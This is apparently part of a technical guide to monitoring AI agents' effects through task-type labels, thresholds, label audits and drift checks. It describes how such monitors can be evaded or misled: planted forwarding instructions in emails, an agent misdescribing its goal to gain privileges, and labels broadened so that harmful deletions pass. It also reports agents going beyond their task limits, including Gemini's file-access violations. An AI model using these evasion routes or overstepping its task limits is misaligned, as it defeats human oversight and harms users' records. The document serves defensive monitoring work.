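When a request matches no task type, the monitor has no useful probabilities to combine, so it needs a fixed rule. Published systems vary widely in how strict that rule is.

RATION's fallback category is its loosest, with every tool and the highest thresholds, so the requests that are hardest to classify get the loosest check. Du and colleagues call this category "full access" on two of their benchmarks. When the model returns an invalid category twice, RATION uses the fallback and doesn't extract the limits the user stated. A request to send "at most two messages" to a named person would then lose both the limit on messages and the limit on recipients. Stated limits provided most of RATION's protection in the tests, so an organisation that copies the design should extract them whether or not the category is valid.

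CSAgent has a separate fallback policy for each function, such as deleting a file or sending an email, so the policy for reading can be permissive while the one for deleting is strict. When CSAgent has no record of a suitable intent or function, it blocks the uncertain action and either asks the user or prompts the agent to plan again. It also logs the missing intent so that developers can add a policy for it. Gong and colleagues did not test the fallback separately, but CSAgent's checks together lowered task completion by 9.33% on average. The loss would probably be smaller with a user available to answer, because the tests ended a task as soon as one check failed.

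*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) describes a system that sends doubtful cases to a person. For a task with no existing policy, a language model writes one, calculates a risk score and estimates its own uncertainty from 0 to 1. The risk score can be that of the riskiest tool the task needs. A security officer has to approve the task if either the risk or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold.

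In the paper's example, the thresholds are 8.0 out of 10 for risk and 0.6 for uncertainty. An agent trying to isolate a compromised database needs a firewall tool with a risk of 9.5, and the model's uncertainty is 0.75, so the request goes to a person. An agent that counts new sales leads and posts the total to a chat channel has a risk of 3.0 and an uncertainty of 0.10, so it proceeds. These numbers are illustrative, as the paper proposes a design and reports no experiments.

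Separate thresholds for risk and uncertainty can miss a request that is moderate on both. If a company measured uncertainty as 1 minus the highest probability, the Patel request would score 0.4 and pass the uncertainty threshold. If deleting customer records had a risk of 7, the request would pass the risk threshold too. A better rule would tolerate less uncertainty as the possible damage grows.

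The read-only default for unlabelled sessions, described earlier, is simpler than any of these and stricter than RATION's. For most organisations, a sensible fallback would let the agent read what the user may read, hold the first change of each kind until a person confirms it, and apply every limit the user stated. The agent would then ask a few questions on unusual requests. If it asks often, the list of task types is probably incomplete.

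### Requests with several tasks

The request "Correct the Patel address, then remove the duplicates from last month's import" contains an update and a clean-up. A classifier whose probabilities must sum to 1 across task types might assign 0.5 to each of these, just as it would for a request that could mean either one. The two cases need opposite treatment, because a user who asks for both tasks has authorised both kinds of effect. The classifier should therefore output a separate yes or no for each type, as Noyan's classifiers did for permissions.

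One way to handle such a request is to combine the baselines. The run may then have any kind of effect that either type permits, and its limit is the sum of the two limits. If the limits are 12 records for the update and 150 for the clean-up, the joint limit is 162. A run can exceed 162 only if at least one part exceeds its own limit, so with both limits at the 99th percentile, no more than 2% of ordinary runs will raise an alert. But the joint baseline can't show which part of the request caused an effect. If the agent deletes 40 records while it should be correcting the address, the count stays well below 162 and raises no alert.

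The other way is to split the request into two runs, each with its own label and threshold. Deletions during the address correction then raise an alert. The orchestrating program should make the split before either run starts, because an agent that decided when one task ended and the next began could assign a deletion to whichever part permits it. A model that divides the text may drop a condition that applies to both parts, such as "but leave anything from this year alone", so each run should also receive the full request.

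A request with two verbs is worth splitting when its parts concern different records and permit different effects. "Find the duplicates and delete them" doesn't need splitting, because the search serves the deletion and ordinary clean-ups already include searching.

In RATION, Du and colleagues put combined requests in a broad "operations" category in some domains and in the fallback category in others. A banking request that combines two tasks can therefore get access to every tool. The thresholds for such a request are the highest of any single category, not a sum across categories, so a long but legitimate combination may still exceed them.

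### Requests whose content lies elsewhere

When a user writes "Do what this email asks", the effects depend on the email's text, which the classifier must not read. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this as a fundamental limit of Conseca, which can't predict which actions to allow when a user asks the agent to carry out tasks from a manager's email.

Conseca blocked the planted forwarding request in every task but one. In that task, the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails, so the policy could not distinguish a colleague's genuine request from an attacker's.

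Blocking everything that depends on outside text is safe but prevents the agent from completing some tasks. In tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, Gong and colleagues treated local files and calendars as trusted, and email and web pages as untrusted. CSAgent reduced attack success from 47.18% to 1.97%, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 53.75% to 35.48%. Gong and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to tasks that needed information from untrusted sources.

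RATION's separate category for delegated work is less restrictive, but its baseline has to cover whatever tasks past emails have contained. If one in ten delegated runs was a large clean-up, a baseline set at the 95th percentile will allow large deletions in every delegated run.

A safer procedure turns the delegated request into an ordinary one:

1. The monitor labels the run "inspect", and the agent reads the email without changing anything.
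2. The agent lists the actions the email asks for.
3. An ordinary program shows the user the list, with the sender's address and the number of records each action would affect.
4. The user approves, edits or rejects it.
5. The classifier labels the approved list as a new request, and a second run starts.

An attacker can still plant an instruction in the email, but the user sees it before it takes effect. If the email asks only for information and the answer goes back to the user, steps 3 to 5 are unnecessary. If the agent will send the answer to anyone else, the user should approve the recipient.

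### When the task changes during a run

A conversation may begin with "Which customers have no phone number?" and continue with "Delete the ones who left before 2020." The label "inspect" fits only the first request.

Agents also change their plans during a run. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) explains that frameworks such as Claude Code typically recognise the user's intent before execution, set up a workflow and keep updating it as the task evolves. The task-type label should not change with these updates. Otherwise, an agent that drifted from looking up records to deleting them would get a higher threshold as a result.

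Existing systems mostly rely on the user to signal that the task has changed. Conseca writes a new policy for each user request, and CSAgent updates the information it takes from the user's instructions when new ones arrive. RATION keeps the category it chose at the start. Fleming and colleagues instead have the agent submit its own description of its goal, and they warn that a malicious agent could word this description to obtain more privileges than it needs. An agent that has honestly misunderstood the user would cause the same problem, because it would describe a task the user did not ask for.

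The table gives rules for an effect monitor. "Count" means the running total of effects that the monitor compares with the threshold.

| Event | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| The user sends a message that sets a different task | Classifies it and starts a new count |
| The user answers a clarifying question | Applies the type the user chose |
| The user writes "continue" or "thanks" | Keeps the label and the count |
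| The user adds a restriction, such as "don't delete anything" | Lowers the limit immediately |
| The agent describes its plan, progress or reasons | Keeps the label |
| An email, web page or tool result contains an instruction | Keeps the label |
| Another agent passes on a task | Uses the original user's instruction |

When a user types "continue", the monitor must not start a new count of the agent's effects, because typing it five times would give the agent five allowances for one task. The monitor should also keep a total for the whole conversation, so that many small tasks can't add up to a large effect unnoticed. If the user sets a new task while the agent is still working on the old one, the monitor can combine the two baselines until the old task ends.

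Some messages make sense only in the context of earlier ones. To classify "Delete them", the classifier needs the user's earlier messages. "Yes, go ahead" is harder because it refers to something the agent proposed, and the proposal may include text from an outside source. The monitor should treat such a reply as approval only for the specific actions that a program displayed to the user, such as deleting 40 named records, and should not use it to broaden the label for the rest of the run.

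Agents sometimes have a good reason to go beyond the original task. An agent correcting the Patel address may find two copies of the account and be unable to save the change until one is deleted. It can explain this to the user and ask about the deletion, but the "update" limits still apply until the user replies.

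## Checking labels against reviewed runs

An organisation can learn how often its task labels are wrong only by having people check some of them. The check has to include runs that raised no alert, because a label that is too broad usually prevents the alert that would have exposed it. An audit has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of runs under each assigned label, whether or not they raised an alert.
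2. Give two reviewers the request and the definitions of the task types, but not the label or anything the agent did.
3. Have each reviewer assign a type alone, and measure how well they agree.
4. Have a third person settle the disagreements.
5. Weight the results by how common each label is, which gives an estimate of the confusion matrix.

### Sampling by label and reweighting

The company with 10,000 ordinary runs has a classifier that labels 94.5% of them correctly. The most dangerous error is labelling an inspect request "clean up", and a simple random sample of 600 runs would contain only about four of these errors. If the company instead reviews 200 runs under each label, it should find about 26. The table shows a typical result.

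| Assigned label | All runs | Reviewed | Truly "inspect" | Truly "update" | Truly "clean up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 6,890 | 200 | 195 | 4 | 1 |
| Update | 2,560 | 200 | 16 | 180 | 4 |
| Clean up | 550 | 200 | 26 | 18 | 156 |

The reviewers agree with 531 of the 600 labels, or 88.5%. This figure is too low for the company as a whole, because "clean up" is the least reliable label and makes up a third of the sample but only 5.5% of all runs. To correct for this, let N_l be the number of runs with label l, n_l the number reviewed, and k(t, l) the number of those that truly belong to type t. Then

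estimated runs of type t with label l = N_l × k(t, l) / n_l

Adding up the correct labels gives an accuracy of 94.5%. Dividing each estimate by the total for its true type gives the confusion matrix. In the raw sample, 156 of 161 genuine clean-ups (97%) have the right label, but this overstates the accuracy, which is 83% after weighting. The single clean-up found under "inspect" represents about 34 runs, so the company should review more runs with that label before relying on this part of the matrix.

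The correction can be large. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two people checked a language model's judgements of whether chatbot users had completed their tasks. They agreed with the model on 52% and 39% of the sample. After reweighting, the estimates of agreement for the whole collection were 72% and 81%.

Equal-sized samples from each label are good for studying individual labels but can be inefficient for estimating overall accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) simulated audits of a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 reviewed answers, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points with equal samples and 2.46 with samples proportional to group size. In the records example, the choice hardly matters for overall accuracy (about ±1.9 points against ±1.8), but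 a proportional sample of 600 would include only 33 runs labelled "clean up".

### What the reviewers see

Reviewers should see what the classifier could have used before the run, which may include the user's earlier messages. In *Rules, Resources, and Restrictions* (2026), the assessor who sorted 147 information requests into 20 types needed to know the task behind each request to interpret it. Reviewers in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) had the preceding conversation and the relevant policy when they reviewed 100 cases.

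Reviewers should not see the assigned label. A reviewer who sees the label "clean up" beside an ambiguous request may look for a reading that fits. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, call the equivalent problem in medicine diagnostic review bias, in which doctors who know that a test was positive may search the reference scan harder for signs of disease. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) avoided this bias in an audit of 1,000 records by hiding both the AI's labels and its reasons from the reviewer.

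The usual measure of agreement between two reviewers is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of requests on which the two reviewers agree. The chance agreement, p_e, is Σ_t a_t × b_t, where a_t and b_t are the shares of requests that the first and second reviewers assigned to type t. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In an example from *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), two obstetricians classified 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. They agreed on 85% of the traces, and the agreement expected by chance was 52%, so kappa was (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

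A high rate of agreement can hide disagreement about a rare type. Suppose that two reviewers each mark 50 of 1,000 requests as clean-ups, but have only 25 in common. They agree on whether a request is a clean-up 95% of the time, yet kappa is only 0.47. When one reviewer chooses "clean up", the other agrees half the time. Vanbelle and colleagues call this last figure the proportion of specific agreement, and the company should calculate it for every type.

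Published values of kappa vary widely. The assessor of the 147 information requests matched the original labels with a kappa of 0.84. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), two people sorting prompts into seven topics reached 0.72, and a language model reached about 0.61 with each of them. For *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people judged whether messages to a chatbot were collaborative or directive. Their agreement was only 0.51, and the classifier scored 0.27 against their majority view. When reviewers agree this little, an audit can't show whether the classifier or the list of types is at fault. The two reviewers in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* had a kappa of 0.25, mostly because they differed on how to treat conversations without a concrete task, such as a user just writing "Hi". A clearer definition might have settled many of those cases.

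Requests whose task type reviewers can't agree on should stay in the results. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) reports that a classifier matched human reviewers on 90.6% to 99.6% of corporate requests, depending on the task type, but it counts only requests where the reviewers reached a consensus. Leaving out unclear requests probably makes a classifier look more accurate. The omission matters more for an effect monitor, because wording that reviewers interpret differently may also mislead the agent. The company should report the share of unclear requests separately, along with the task types the reviewers considered.

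### How many runs to review

To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d with 95% confidence, the company needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

reviewed runs. For an error rate of 6% and a margin of 2 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.0564 / 0.0004, or about 540. The company needs that many for each type whose error rate it wants to know, so three types take about 1,620. Halving the margin would quadruple the number. If only 550 runs have a particular label, about 270 reviews are enough to describe those runs, but not to predict the error rate of future ones.

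The formula assumes that the company decides the sample size in advance. If the company checks the results after every batch and stops as soon as they look good, the margin no longer holds. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, ATLAS, that gives valid margins whenever the reviewers stop. In a test on 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, ATLAS needed a median of 603 reviews to estimate the error rate to within 2 points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method with the same kind of guarantee. ATLAS also directs reviewers to the groups of records where corrections are hardest to predict. Without that feature it needed 814 reviews, so most of the reduction came from other parts of the method.

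Both the formula and ATLAS treat the reviewers as always right. If the classifier mislabels 5.5% of requests and the reviewers independently misjudge 3%, the audit will measure an error rate of about 8%.

Replacing the reviewers with a language model often doesn't save work, because people still have to measure how often the model is wrong. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairs of models, in which one model answered questions and the other judged the answers. On a text benchmark, only six pairs would have needed fewer human labels than having people check the answers directly, and on a benchmark with images, none would have. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have taken about four times as many human labels as a direct check.

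### Weighting errors by their effect

Plain accuracy counts every wrong label equally, but confusing two types that share a baseline doesn't change the expected effects. Suppose the company had made address corrections and changes to contact preferences separate types, each with a limit of 12 changed records. Classifier A mislabels 60 of 1,000 requests. In 55 cases it confuses these two types, and in the other five it labels an inspect request "clean up". Classifier B mislabels only 30, but all of them are inspect requests labelled "clean up". B is more accurate (97% against 94%), yet it applies the "clean up" limit of 150 deletions to 30 requests for information, six times as many as A.

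Lin and colleagues had a similar reason for looking beyond the error rate. Conservation schemes may pay landowners according to the diversity of species on their land. Mistaking cattle for lions can raise the payment substantially, while confusing two common, closely related species may barely change it. In the Kenyan data, the original labels gave a diversity score of 8.16, and the corrected labels gave 4.94. Their method therefore assigns a weight to each confusion:

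weighted error = (1 / N) × Σ_t Σ_l C(t, l) × D(t, l)

C(t, l) is the number of runs of true type t with label l, and D(t, l) is how serious that confusion is, from 0 to 1. If D is 1 for every wrong label, the average of D over all runs is the plain error rate. For an effect monitor, D should be zero whenever t and l have the same baseline.

One useful weight for a labelling error is how much it lowers the monitor's chance of catching a harmful run. When an inspect request is labelled correctly, the company's monitor catches 99% of deletions the size of a clean-up. It catches 60% if the label is "update" and 1% if it is "clean up", so the weights are 0.39 and 0.98. The 210 inspect runs labelled "update" add 82 to the sum, and the 70 labelled "clean up" add 69. Together, these errors reduce detection about as much as leaving 150 inspect runs unmonitored. The company should calculate a separate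 score for false alerts, because different labelling errors cause them.

A random audit of 540 runs would include only about one of the company's 20 harmful runs, so reviewers should also check the label of every confirmed harmful run.

### RATION's 100 assignments

Du and colleagues checked 100 RATION category assignments by hand, which is one of the few published checks of task labels for agents. Even if they found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%, because the 95% upper limit after n checks without an error is roughly 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 checks without an error. The published lists contain 86 categories besides the fallbacks, so if the 100 tasks came from all of them, each category was checked about once on average.

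Du and colleagues don't report how many people did the inspection, whether they saw the chosen category first, or how well they agreed. Checking that a category is consistent with a request is also a weaker test than choosing one independently, because an ambiguous request may be consistent with two categories. Benchmark requests may also be clearer than real ones, since a benchmark needs a definite result to score. The inspection is a sign that the method can work, but an organisation should measure the error rate on its own requests.

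### Investigating an alert

When a run raises an alert, a reviewer who hasn't seen its effects should first check the label by reading the request and assigning a type, as in the audit. An investigator then applies the threshold for that type and examines what the agent did.

A reviewer can't close an alert just because the label was wrong, since the agent may also have made a mistake. Suppose a user asks the agent to correct the postcodes for six accounts, the classifier returns "inspect", and the agent changes nine records. The correct label, "update", has a threshold of 12, so nine changes would be below it, but the agent still changed three records that the user hadn't mentioned. The company has to repair those records and correct the label.

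Reviewers who look at the effects first may choose the type that best fits them. If the agent deleted 40 records on an inspect request, they would label the request "clean up", and the alert would disappear. If the company then trains its classifier on that run, the classifier will learn to label similar questions "clean up".

An investigator who always did this would in effect use only the loosest threshold, because any effect that is normal for some task type would pass. In the records example that threshold is 150, higher than the 110 the company could have used without any labels. Pavlou and colleagues call a similar circularity *incorporation bias*, in which a test's result helps determine the standard for judging the test. One study of scans for faulty brain shunts judged the scans by whether surgeons decided to operate, but the surgeons had looked at the scans before deciding.

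Sometimes the effects lead an investigator to notice something in the request that the reviewer missed. The investigator should then point to the words that justify a different type and ask a second reviewer, who also hasn't seen the effects, to confirm the new label. As with a change of task during a run, the agent's explanation can't justify a new label. If the wording is still unclear, the investigator can ask the user what they wanted before telling them what the agent did.

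Judging the effect takes much more context than judging the label. Snowflake, a data platform company, reviewed 610 internal agent sessions that its detector had flagged for dangerous activity. The reviewers looked at the original requests, the agents' actions, evidence of authorisation and the outcomes.

| Result of the review | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Authorised engineering and security work | 561 |
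| Needed more context | 26 |
| Confirmed detection | 21 |
| Candidate detection | 2 |

About 92% of the sessions were authorised, though many involved work that looked risky, such as security reviews and permission checks. The detector looks for cyber misuse and isn't based on task types, so these numbers can't be used to predict the false-alert rate of an effect monitor. But they show how often an investigator may need to know who authorised the work and within what limits. In a separate trial with security testers, Snowflake's system initially found risky activity by every participant, but raised no alerts once it considered what they were authorised to test. For a deletion of customer records, the equivalent evidence might be a manager's approval in a ticket.

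A review of flagged sessions can't show what the detector missed. In another trial, on about 12,000 runs by agents working for engineers, Snowflake had three language models examine every run, including those its system had judged harmless. People then reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. A company can also look for missed alerts during its label audit. After the reviewers have recorded each run's task type, an investigator can check the effects of the same runs for changes that nobody requested.

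## Keeping task types stable over time

An audit shows only how accurate the labels were when the reviewers drew their sample. Suppose the company whose monitor raised 279 false alerts on 10,000 ordinary runs gets 378 on the next 10,000. Users may be asking for a different mix of tasks, or for something that isn't on the list of types. Someone may have changed the classifier or the type descriptions. Or the agent may have a new model or new tools that changed its effects within each type. An alert chart looks the same in all four cases, but each needs a different repair.

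### A test for each kind of change

Two of the tests use a *frozen set*, a fixed collection of perhaps 1,000 past requests that the company stores with their labels and effects. It should include many requests of the rare types.

| What may have changed | Test | Sign that it has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling system | Classify the frozen set again | Identical requests get different labels |
| Agent's effects within a type | Have the agent repeat the frozen requests on a copy of the records | Effects differ although the requests don't |
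| Mix of tasks | Estimate the true share of each type from reviewed runs, and multiply by that type's old alert rate | The result matches the new number of alerts |
| Kinds of task | Track the fallback type and review low-confidence labels | More new requests fit no type, while the frozen set gets the same labels as before |

The company should start with the frozen set, because users can't have caused a difference in requests that haven't changed.

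In this example, "inspect" has fallen from 70% to 60% of runs, "update" is still 25%, and "clean up" has risen from 5% to 15%. The classifier's usual errors cause false alerts on about 1% of genuine inspect runs, 6% of updates and 11% of clean-ups. At those rates, the new mix produces 378 false alerts, so the change in mix accounts for the whole increase.

The company would get the wrong answer if it used the assigned labels instead of the true types. Multiplying the new label counts by the old alert rate for each label predicts 258 alerts, a decrease. Most false alerts on genuine clean-up tasks happen when the classifier has labelled those tasks "inspect" or "update", so tasks labelled "clean up" have a very low alert rate.

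### Measuring a change in the mix

The *population stability index* (PSI) summarises how far a mix has moved:

PSI = Σₜ (qₜ − pₜ) × ln(qₜ / pₜ)

Here pₜ is the old share of type t and qₜ is the new share. In the example, "inspect" contributes −0.10 × ln(0.60 / 0.70), or 0.015. "Update" contributes nothing, and "clean up" contributes 0.10 × ln(3), or 0.110. The total is about 0.125.

A common rule of thumb treats PSI values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major shift. By that rule this change is moderate, although the share of clean-ups, the riskiest type, has tripled. If clean-ups had stayed at 5% and "update" had grown from 25% to 40% at the expense of "inspect", the PSI would be 0.107, nearly as high. The classifier's errors also make the shift in clean-ups look smaller. When the PSI is calculated from the assigned labels, it is only 0.093, which counts as stable. The company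 should therefore track the share of each high-effect type separately.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, shows how much a real mix of tasks can change. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% (Anthropic, 2026). If the rest was work both times, the PSI is about 0.045. A later report found that personal use rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends (Anthropic, 2026), which gives a PSI of about 0.09, roughly twice the PSI for the three-month change.

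A company should compare whole weeks with whole weeks and allow for holidays and deadlines. Anthropic attributes part of the drop in coursework to winter holidays. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

Comparing only two dates can hide a change between them. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 37.2% of conversations in the first study, by Handa and colleagues, which used data from December 2024 and January 2025. The share was 35% in February 2026, and Anthropic reports that it had fallen by 18% since August 2025. If that is a relative fall, the share was about 43% in August.

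A software change can also shift the measured mix of task types, even when users' requests stay the same. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, splits a job into smaller calls to the model, and the Economic Index labels each call as a separate task. If a company's orchestrating program starts splitting requests this way, the shares of its task types will change.

### Detecting new kinds of task

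The simplest sign of new kinds of work is a rise in the share of requests that get the fallback type. If it rises from 2% to 5% in a week with 1,000 requests, 30 more requests than usual have matched none of the listed types, which is too many to be chance. A steady share doesn't rule out new kinds of work, so the company should also repeat the review of low-confidence labels that it used to find gaps in its first list of types.

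A fixed list of tasks can hide new work. In the Economic Index, Anthropic found that almost all the tasks in its February sample had appeared in earlier samples, but this was partly because every conversation had to match a task in O*NET, the US occupational database. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that O*NET's static descriptions can't account for entirely new tasks.

Growth in a familiar task type can affect an agent's risk more than the appearance of a new one. Among programs that use Claude through Anthropic's API, two kinds of automated work at least doubled their share in three months: sales outreach, including drafting cold emails, and market trading, including proposing specific investments. If a company's agent can send those emails or place those trades, this growth affects its risk more than a new type of harmless question would.

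### Comparing two versions of the types

When the labelling system itself changes, the company needs to know how different the new version is from the old one. The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI), used earlier to compare clusters with human labels, can also compare two versions of a list. It counts pairs of requests that each version puts in the same type:

ARI = (P_both − P_chance) / ((P_old + P_new) / 2 − P_chance)

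P_old and P_new are the numbers of pairs that the old and new versions group together, and P_both is the number that both versions group together. P_chance is P_old × P_new divided by the number of possible pairs.

The customer records example has a thousand runs, of which 700 are "inspect", 200 are "update" and 100 are "clean up". One possible revision divides "inspect" into types of 420 and 280 runs, both with a threshold of zero. A second keeps the three types but moves 40 requests for information into "clean up", where the agent may delete up to 150 records. For the first revision, P_old is 269,500, P_new and P_both are each 151,900, and P_chance is about 81,960, so the ARI is 0.54.

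| Measure | "Inspect" divided in two | 40 "inspect" requests moved to "clean up" |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Label churn | 0% | 4% |
| Alert decisions changed, using actual effects | 0% | About 0% |
| Alert decisions changed on "inspect" requests, assuming 40 deletions each | 0% | 5.7% |

The harmless revision has a much worse ARI. *Label churn*, the share of identical requests that get a different label, is more informative, as long as the company first maps both new "inspect" types to the old one. A prompted language model may not repeat its labels exactly, so the company can classify the frozen set twice with the same version to measure how much churn is noise.

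The most relevant measure is the share of alert decisions that change, but calculating it only from the runs' actual effects can make a dangerous revision look safe. The 40 misplaced requests came from runs that deleted nothing, so a threshold of 150 doesn't change their alert decisions. The company should also calculate the share as if each run had a standard harmful effect. With 40 deletions per run, for example, 40 of the 700 "inspect" requests lose their alerts. The company should count lost and new alerts separately, because a single total could hide an increase in missed alerts if false alerts decreased.

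### How much generated categories vary

A company that has a language model draw up its types again should expect a different list, even from the same data. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, repeatedly gave eight models the same 100 customer-support records and asked for the main reasons for feedback, pain points and feature requests. They compared every pair of answers to the same question using *theme churn*:

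theme churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in the two answers, and M is the number that match in meaning. If two answers have five themes each and share two, theme churn is 0.6. The eight models averaged between 0.616 and 0.877, so even the most stable model repeated fewer than half its themes, on average, from one answer to the next.

Theme churn for Claude Fable 5 rose with more data, from 0.552 with 100 records to 0.623 with 1,000 and 0.726 with 5,000, though the last figure rests on only three valid answers per question. Claude Opus 4.8 still had a theme churn of 0.765 on 1,000 records when told to use standard labels and stable boundaries. When an agent using the same model looked up a stored list of themes and each record's stored labels, theme churn fell to 0.104, and the counts for themes that appeared in both answers were identical.

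This is good evidence for storing types and labels instead of generating them each time. The stored list was more stable under every rule for matching theme names, but the exact numbers depend on how strict the rule is. The figure for Fable on 100 records ranged from 0.357 to 0.812. Bagal and colleagues measured stability, not correctness, and they warn that rebuilding the stored list could bring the instability back. Their questions also asked for only the top few themes, which may change more easily than a complete list of task types.

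In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested complete lists of categories by generating them five times for the same 81 software issues, using five models and two methods. TnT-LLM has a language model draft and revise the categories, while CLIMB first clusters embeddings and then has a model name the groups. Both had instructions to match the size of a list made by human experts.

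| Difference between highest and lowest of five generations | TnT-LLM | CLIMB |
|---|---|---|
| Share of human categories recovered | 3 to 16 points | 3 to 11 points |
| Similarity to the human structure, on a 100-point scale | 5 to 22 points | 2 to 10 points |
| Size relative to the human list | 14% to 29% | 0% for four models, 14% for one |

Clustering first made the structure more stable, probably because it leaves fewer decisions to the language model. These figures may understate the instability, because two generated lists can match the human one equally well and still differ from each other. They also come from a single small dataset, the cheapest of the eight in the study.

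New lists are cheap to generate. On the eight datasets, CLIMB cost between $0.09 and $1.19 per list on average. The larger problem for an effect monitor is that a new list leaves it without comparable baselines.

### Splitting, merging and pruning clusters

A company can avoid regenerating the whole list by changing only the clusters that have become unsuitable. In *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026), Pattnayak, Chowdhuri and colleagues did this for a cloud provider's support chats. They started with about 148,000 customer concerns from six months of chats, sorted into 614 clusters across seven service groups such as storage and billing. They then added 400 to 500 new chats a day for 90 days.

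For each new concern, the system finds the five clusters in its service group with the most similar centres, and a language model chooses among them. Concerns that match none go into a pool, and at least ten similar ones can form a new cluster. Three rules change the existing clusters:

- **Split.** If the clusters in a service group have become less distinct, the system checks each cluster's average distance from its centre. When that distance is at least two standard deviations above its earlier average, a language model divides the cluster.
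- **Merge.** If the centres of two clusters in one service group have a cosine similarity above 0.92, a language model reads their names, summaries and sample concerns and decides whether to combine them.
- **Prune.** If a cluster has had no new concerns for 30 days and contains fewer than about ten, a language model checks whether it is obsolete. The system archives pruned clusters and does not delete them.

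Over the 90 days, the system made 61 splits and 12 prunes. It also found 43 possible merges, of which the language model approved 31. (The paper's conclusion gives 34 merges, and one appendix gives 46 splits above a table that adds up to 61.) After the merges, the average silhouette score rose from 0.63 to 0.70. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when items are closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. Cluster quality stayed within about 20% of its starting level with the refinements and declined without them.

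The procedure kept the clusters distinct, but 104 changes in 90 days is more than one a day. A task type with two runs a week has only about 26 runs in 90 days, fewer than half of the 59 needed for a reliable 95th percentile. If such a type changed every few months and its baseline restarted each time, it would never have a reliable threshold.

The rules are also based on the similarity of the clusters' text, so an effect monitor can't use them unchanged. In Basu's example, "check email" and "send email" had a similarity of 0.91, just below the merging threshold of 0.92. Another embedding model might well put the pair above it. Before merging two types, a company should therefore compare their effects, as it did when drawing up the list. It should also exempt rare tasks with large effects from pruning, because a type for closing the year-end accounts would go unused for eleven months and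 look obsolete.

### How far models differ on the same task

A new model can change the agent's effects even when the requests and labels stay the same. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) gave 18 models the same 86 everyday tasks, three times each. A language model classified every run on 23 aspects of behaviour, such as when the agent searched the web, ran code or asked the user a question. On a scale where 1 means identical habits, the average similarity between two models was 0.80.

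Models from the same family were often more alike. The GPT-5.6 models averaged 0.93, but the Claude models averaged only 0.77, with an especially large gap between Opus and Haiku. Switching to a smaller or larger model from the same developer can therefore change behaviour as much as switching to a competitor's model.

Some prompts also change how a model behaves. When Song and colleagues instructed Gemma 4 31B to search the web only after its first substantial answer, the share of runs in which it did so rose from 4% to 37%. Other instructions had almost no effect. Asking models how they normally behave is a poor substitute for testing them, because their answers matched their most common behaviour on only 51% of the aspects, compared with 33% for random answers.

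AgentHabit measures how agents work, and its agents had few tools that could leave lasting effects. *AcademiClaw* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring effects. It ran six models on the same 80 tasks from university students, using the same agent software and tools.

| Model | Tool calls per task | Shell commands per task | File reads per task | Boundary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
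| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 83.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 13.9 | 5.0 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 42.0 | 1.5 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 26 | 12.6 | 5.7 | 34.4 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 37 | 24.0 | 6.3 | 76.3 |

The boundary score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when an agent goes beyond the limits of its task. Gemini's runs included 217 severe violations, mostly involving files outside its assigned folder. Gemini also ran about five times as many shell commands as GPT-5.4, so a threshold based on GPT-5.4's commands would probably flag many of Gemini's ordinary runs. Even between the two Claude models, which passed the same share of tasks, one read more than twice as many files as the other.

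Each model tried each task only once, so the results can't separate differences between models from variation between runs. An average over 80 tasks is unlikely to differ fivefold by chance, but the smaller gaps are less certain.

The software around the model can also matter. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5, and found more autonomy in Claude Code than in its chat and office products for 26 of 31 kinds of output. Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher when both used Sonnet models.

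### When to rebuild the baselines

These differences are large enough that a company should rebuild every baseline when it moves its agent to another model family or to different agent software. If the agent gets a new tool that can change, delete or send something, the company should rebuild the baselines for all task types that may use the tool. If the company only switches to a new model in the same family, a new system prompt or a new reasoning setting, it can test the old baselines before deciding whether to rebuild them.

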